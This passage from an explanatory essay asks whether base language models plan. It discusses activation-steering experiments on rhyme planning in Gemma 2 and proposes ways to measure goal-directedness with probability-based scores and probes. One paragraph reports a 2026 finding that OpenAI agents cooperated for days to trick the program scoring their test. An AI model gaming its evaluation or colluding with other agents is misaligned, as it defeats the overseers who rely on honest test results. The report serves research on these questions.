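After a line about a bird's wing, for example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers altered the activity at only one position, before the second line began, yet several words before the new rhyme also changed to fit it. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The main exceptions were small base models that rhymed badly even without the change.

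Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line help to reach the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in that word. Every model supplied the original rhyme word more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. The earlier words had therefore made the planned ending more likely.

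Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing means-end behaviour inside a model. The rhyme representation selects an ending and affects the words before it. When researchers change the ending, the model finds different words to lead up to it. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, by contrast, selected an operation.

It may seem odd that next-token training would produce this, since it never rewards a word for what it leads to. But people who write verse often have the rhyme in mind before they write the line, so a model can predict the middle of the line better if it has already considered how the line might end:

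P(middle words | first line) = Σ P(middle words | rhyme, first line) × P(rhyme | first line)

The sum is over the possible rhymes. A model that follows this formula completes a pattern by using a representation of the end to choose the means.

This supports only limited conclusions. The end is a word in the text, and nothing indicates that the model values it. Maar and colleagues found something similar in question answering, where a model about to answer "elephant" prepares by writing "an". Choosing the right article is planning only in a very modest sense. Clearing a block out of the way takes more steps, and a model that can plan a rhyme might still be unable to plan that.

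### What would work on a base model

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report in which METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents cooperated for days to trick the program that scored their test. This behaviour looks goal-directed, but OpenAI trained these tool-using systems very differently from GPT-3, so it doesn't show what next-token prediction produces by itself.

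The utility-based measure is the easiest to use for a base model, because it needs only probabilities and a situation in which different answers lead to different outcomes. The prompts about Mira and the two levers could serve as that situation, with the goal that she gets a food she can still eat. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the model chooses "blue" with probability 0.85 when blue is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. The right lever therefore gets a probability of 0.85 in one case and 0.40 in the other, an average of 0.625, which gives a score of about 0.03 out of a possible 0.69. A model that ignored her illness would score 0.

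The low score shows that a detectable effect can still be weak. But the score has to be reported with the direction of the effect, because a model that became more likely to choose the food that made Mira ill could also score 0.03. The goal would also be Mira's, and the model might not share it.

Everitt and colleagues' formula would be harder to apply to a base model, which needs demonstrations to take part in a block task at all. If each demonstration shows three measurements per block, the model may take three simply to match the pattern. One could keep the same demonstrations but state in the new case that the ruler is now exact. A model that measures to find the tallest blocks should then measure each block once, while one that copies the demonstrations would still take three measurements. GPT-3 would also have been at a disadvantage because its context could hold only a few such demonstrations.

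Outside researchers could never use probes on GPT-3 or change its internal activity. The rhyme experiments make it more plausible that GPT-3 planned a few words ahead, since much smaller base models did. They don't establish it, because those models are several years newer and were trained on different text.

The same technique could test whether an open base model represents the outcome that Mira wants. Researchers would record the model's activity after prompts in which the dax made her ill and after prompts in which the wug did, then add the difference to the model's activity on a new prompt. If this changed the answer from "blue" to "green", it might have changed which food the model represents her as wanting, or only made the word "green" more likely. To distinguish these, they could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the owner switched the foods overnight. Adding the difference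 should then push the answer towards "blue" if it changes the food she is represented as wanting, but still towards "green" if it only makes that word more likely.
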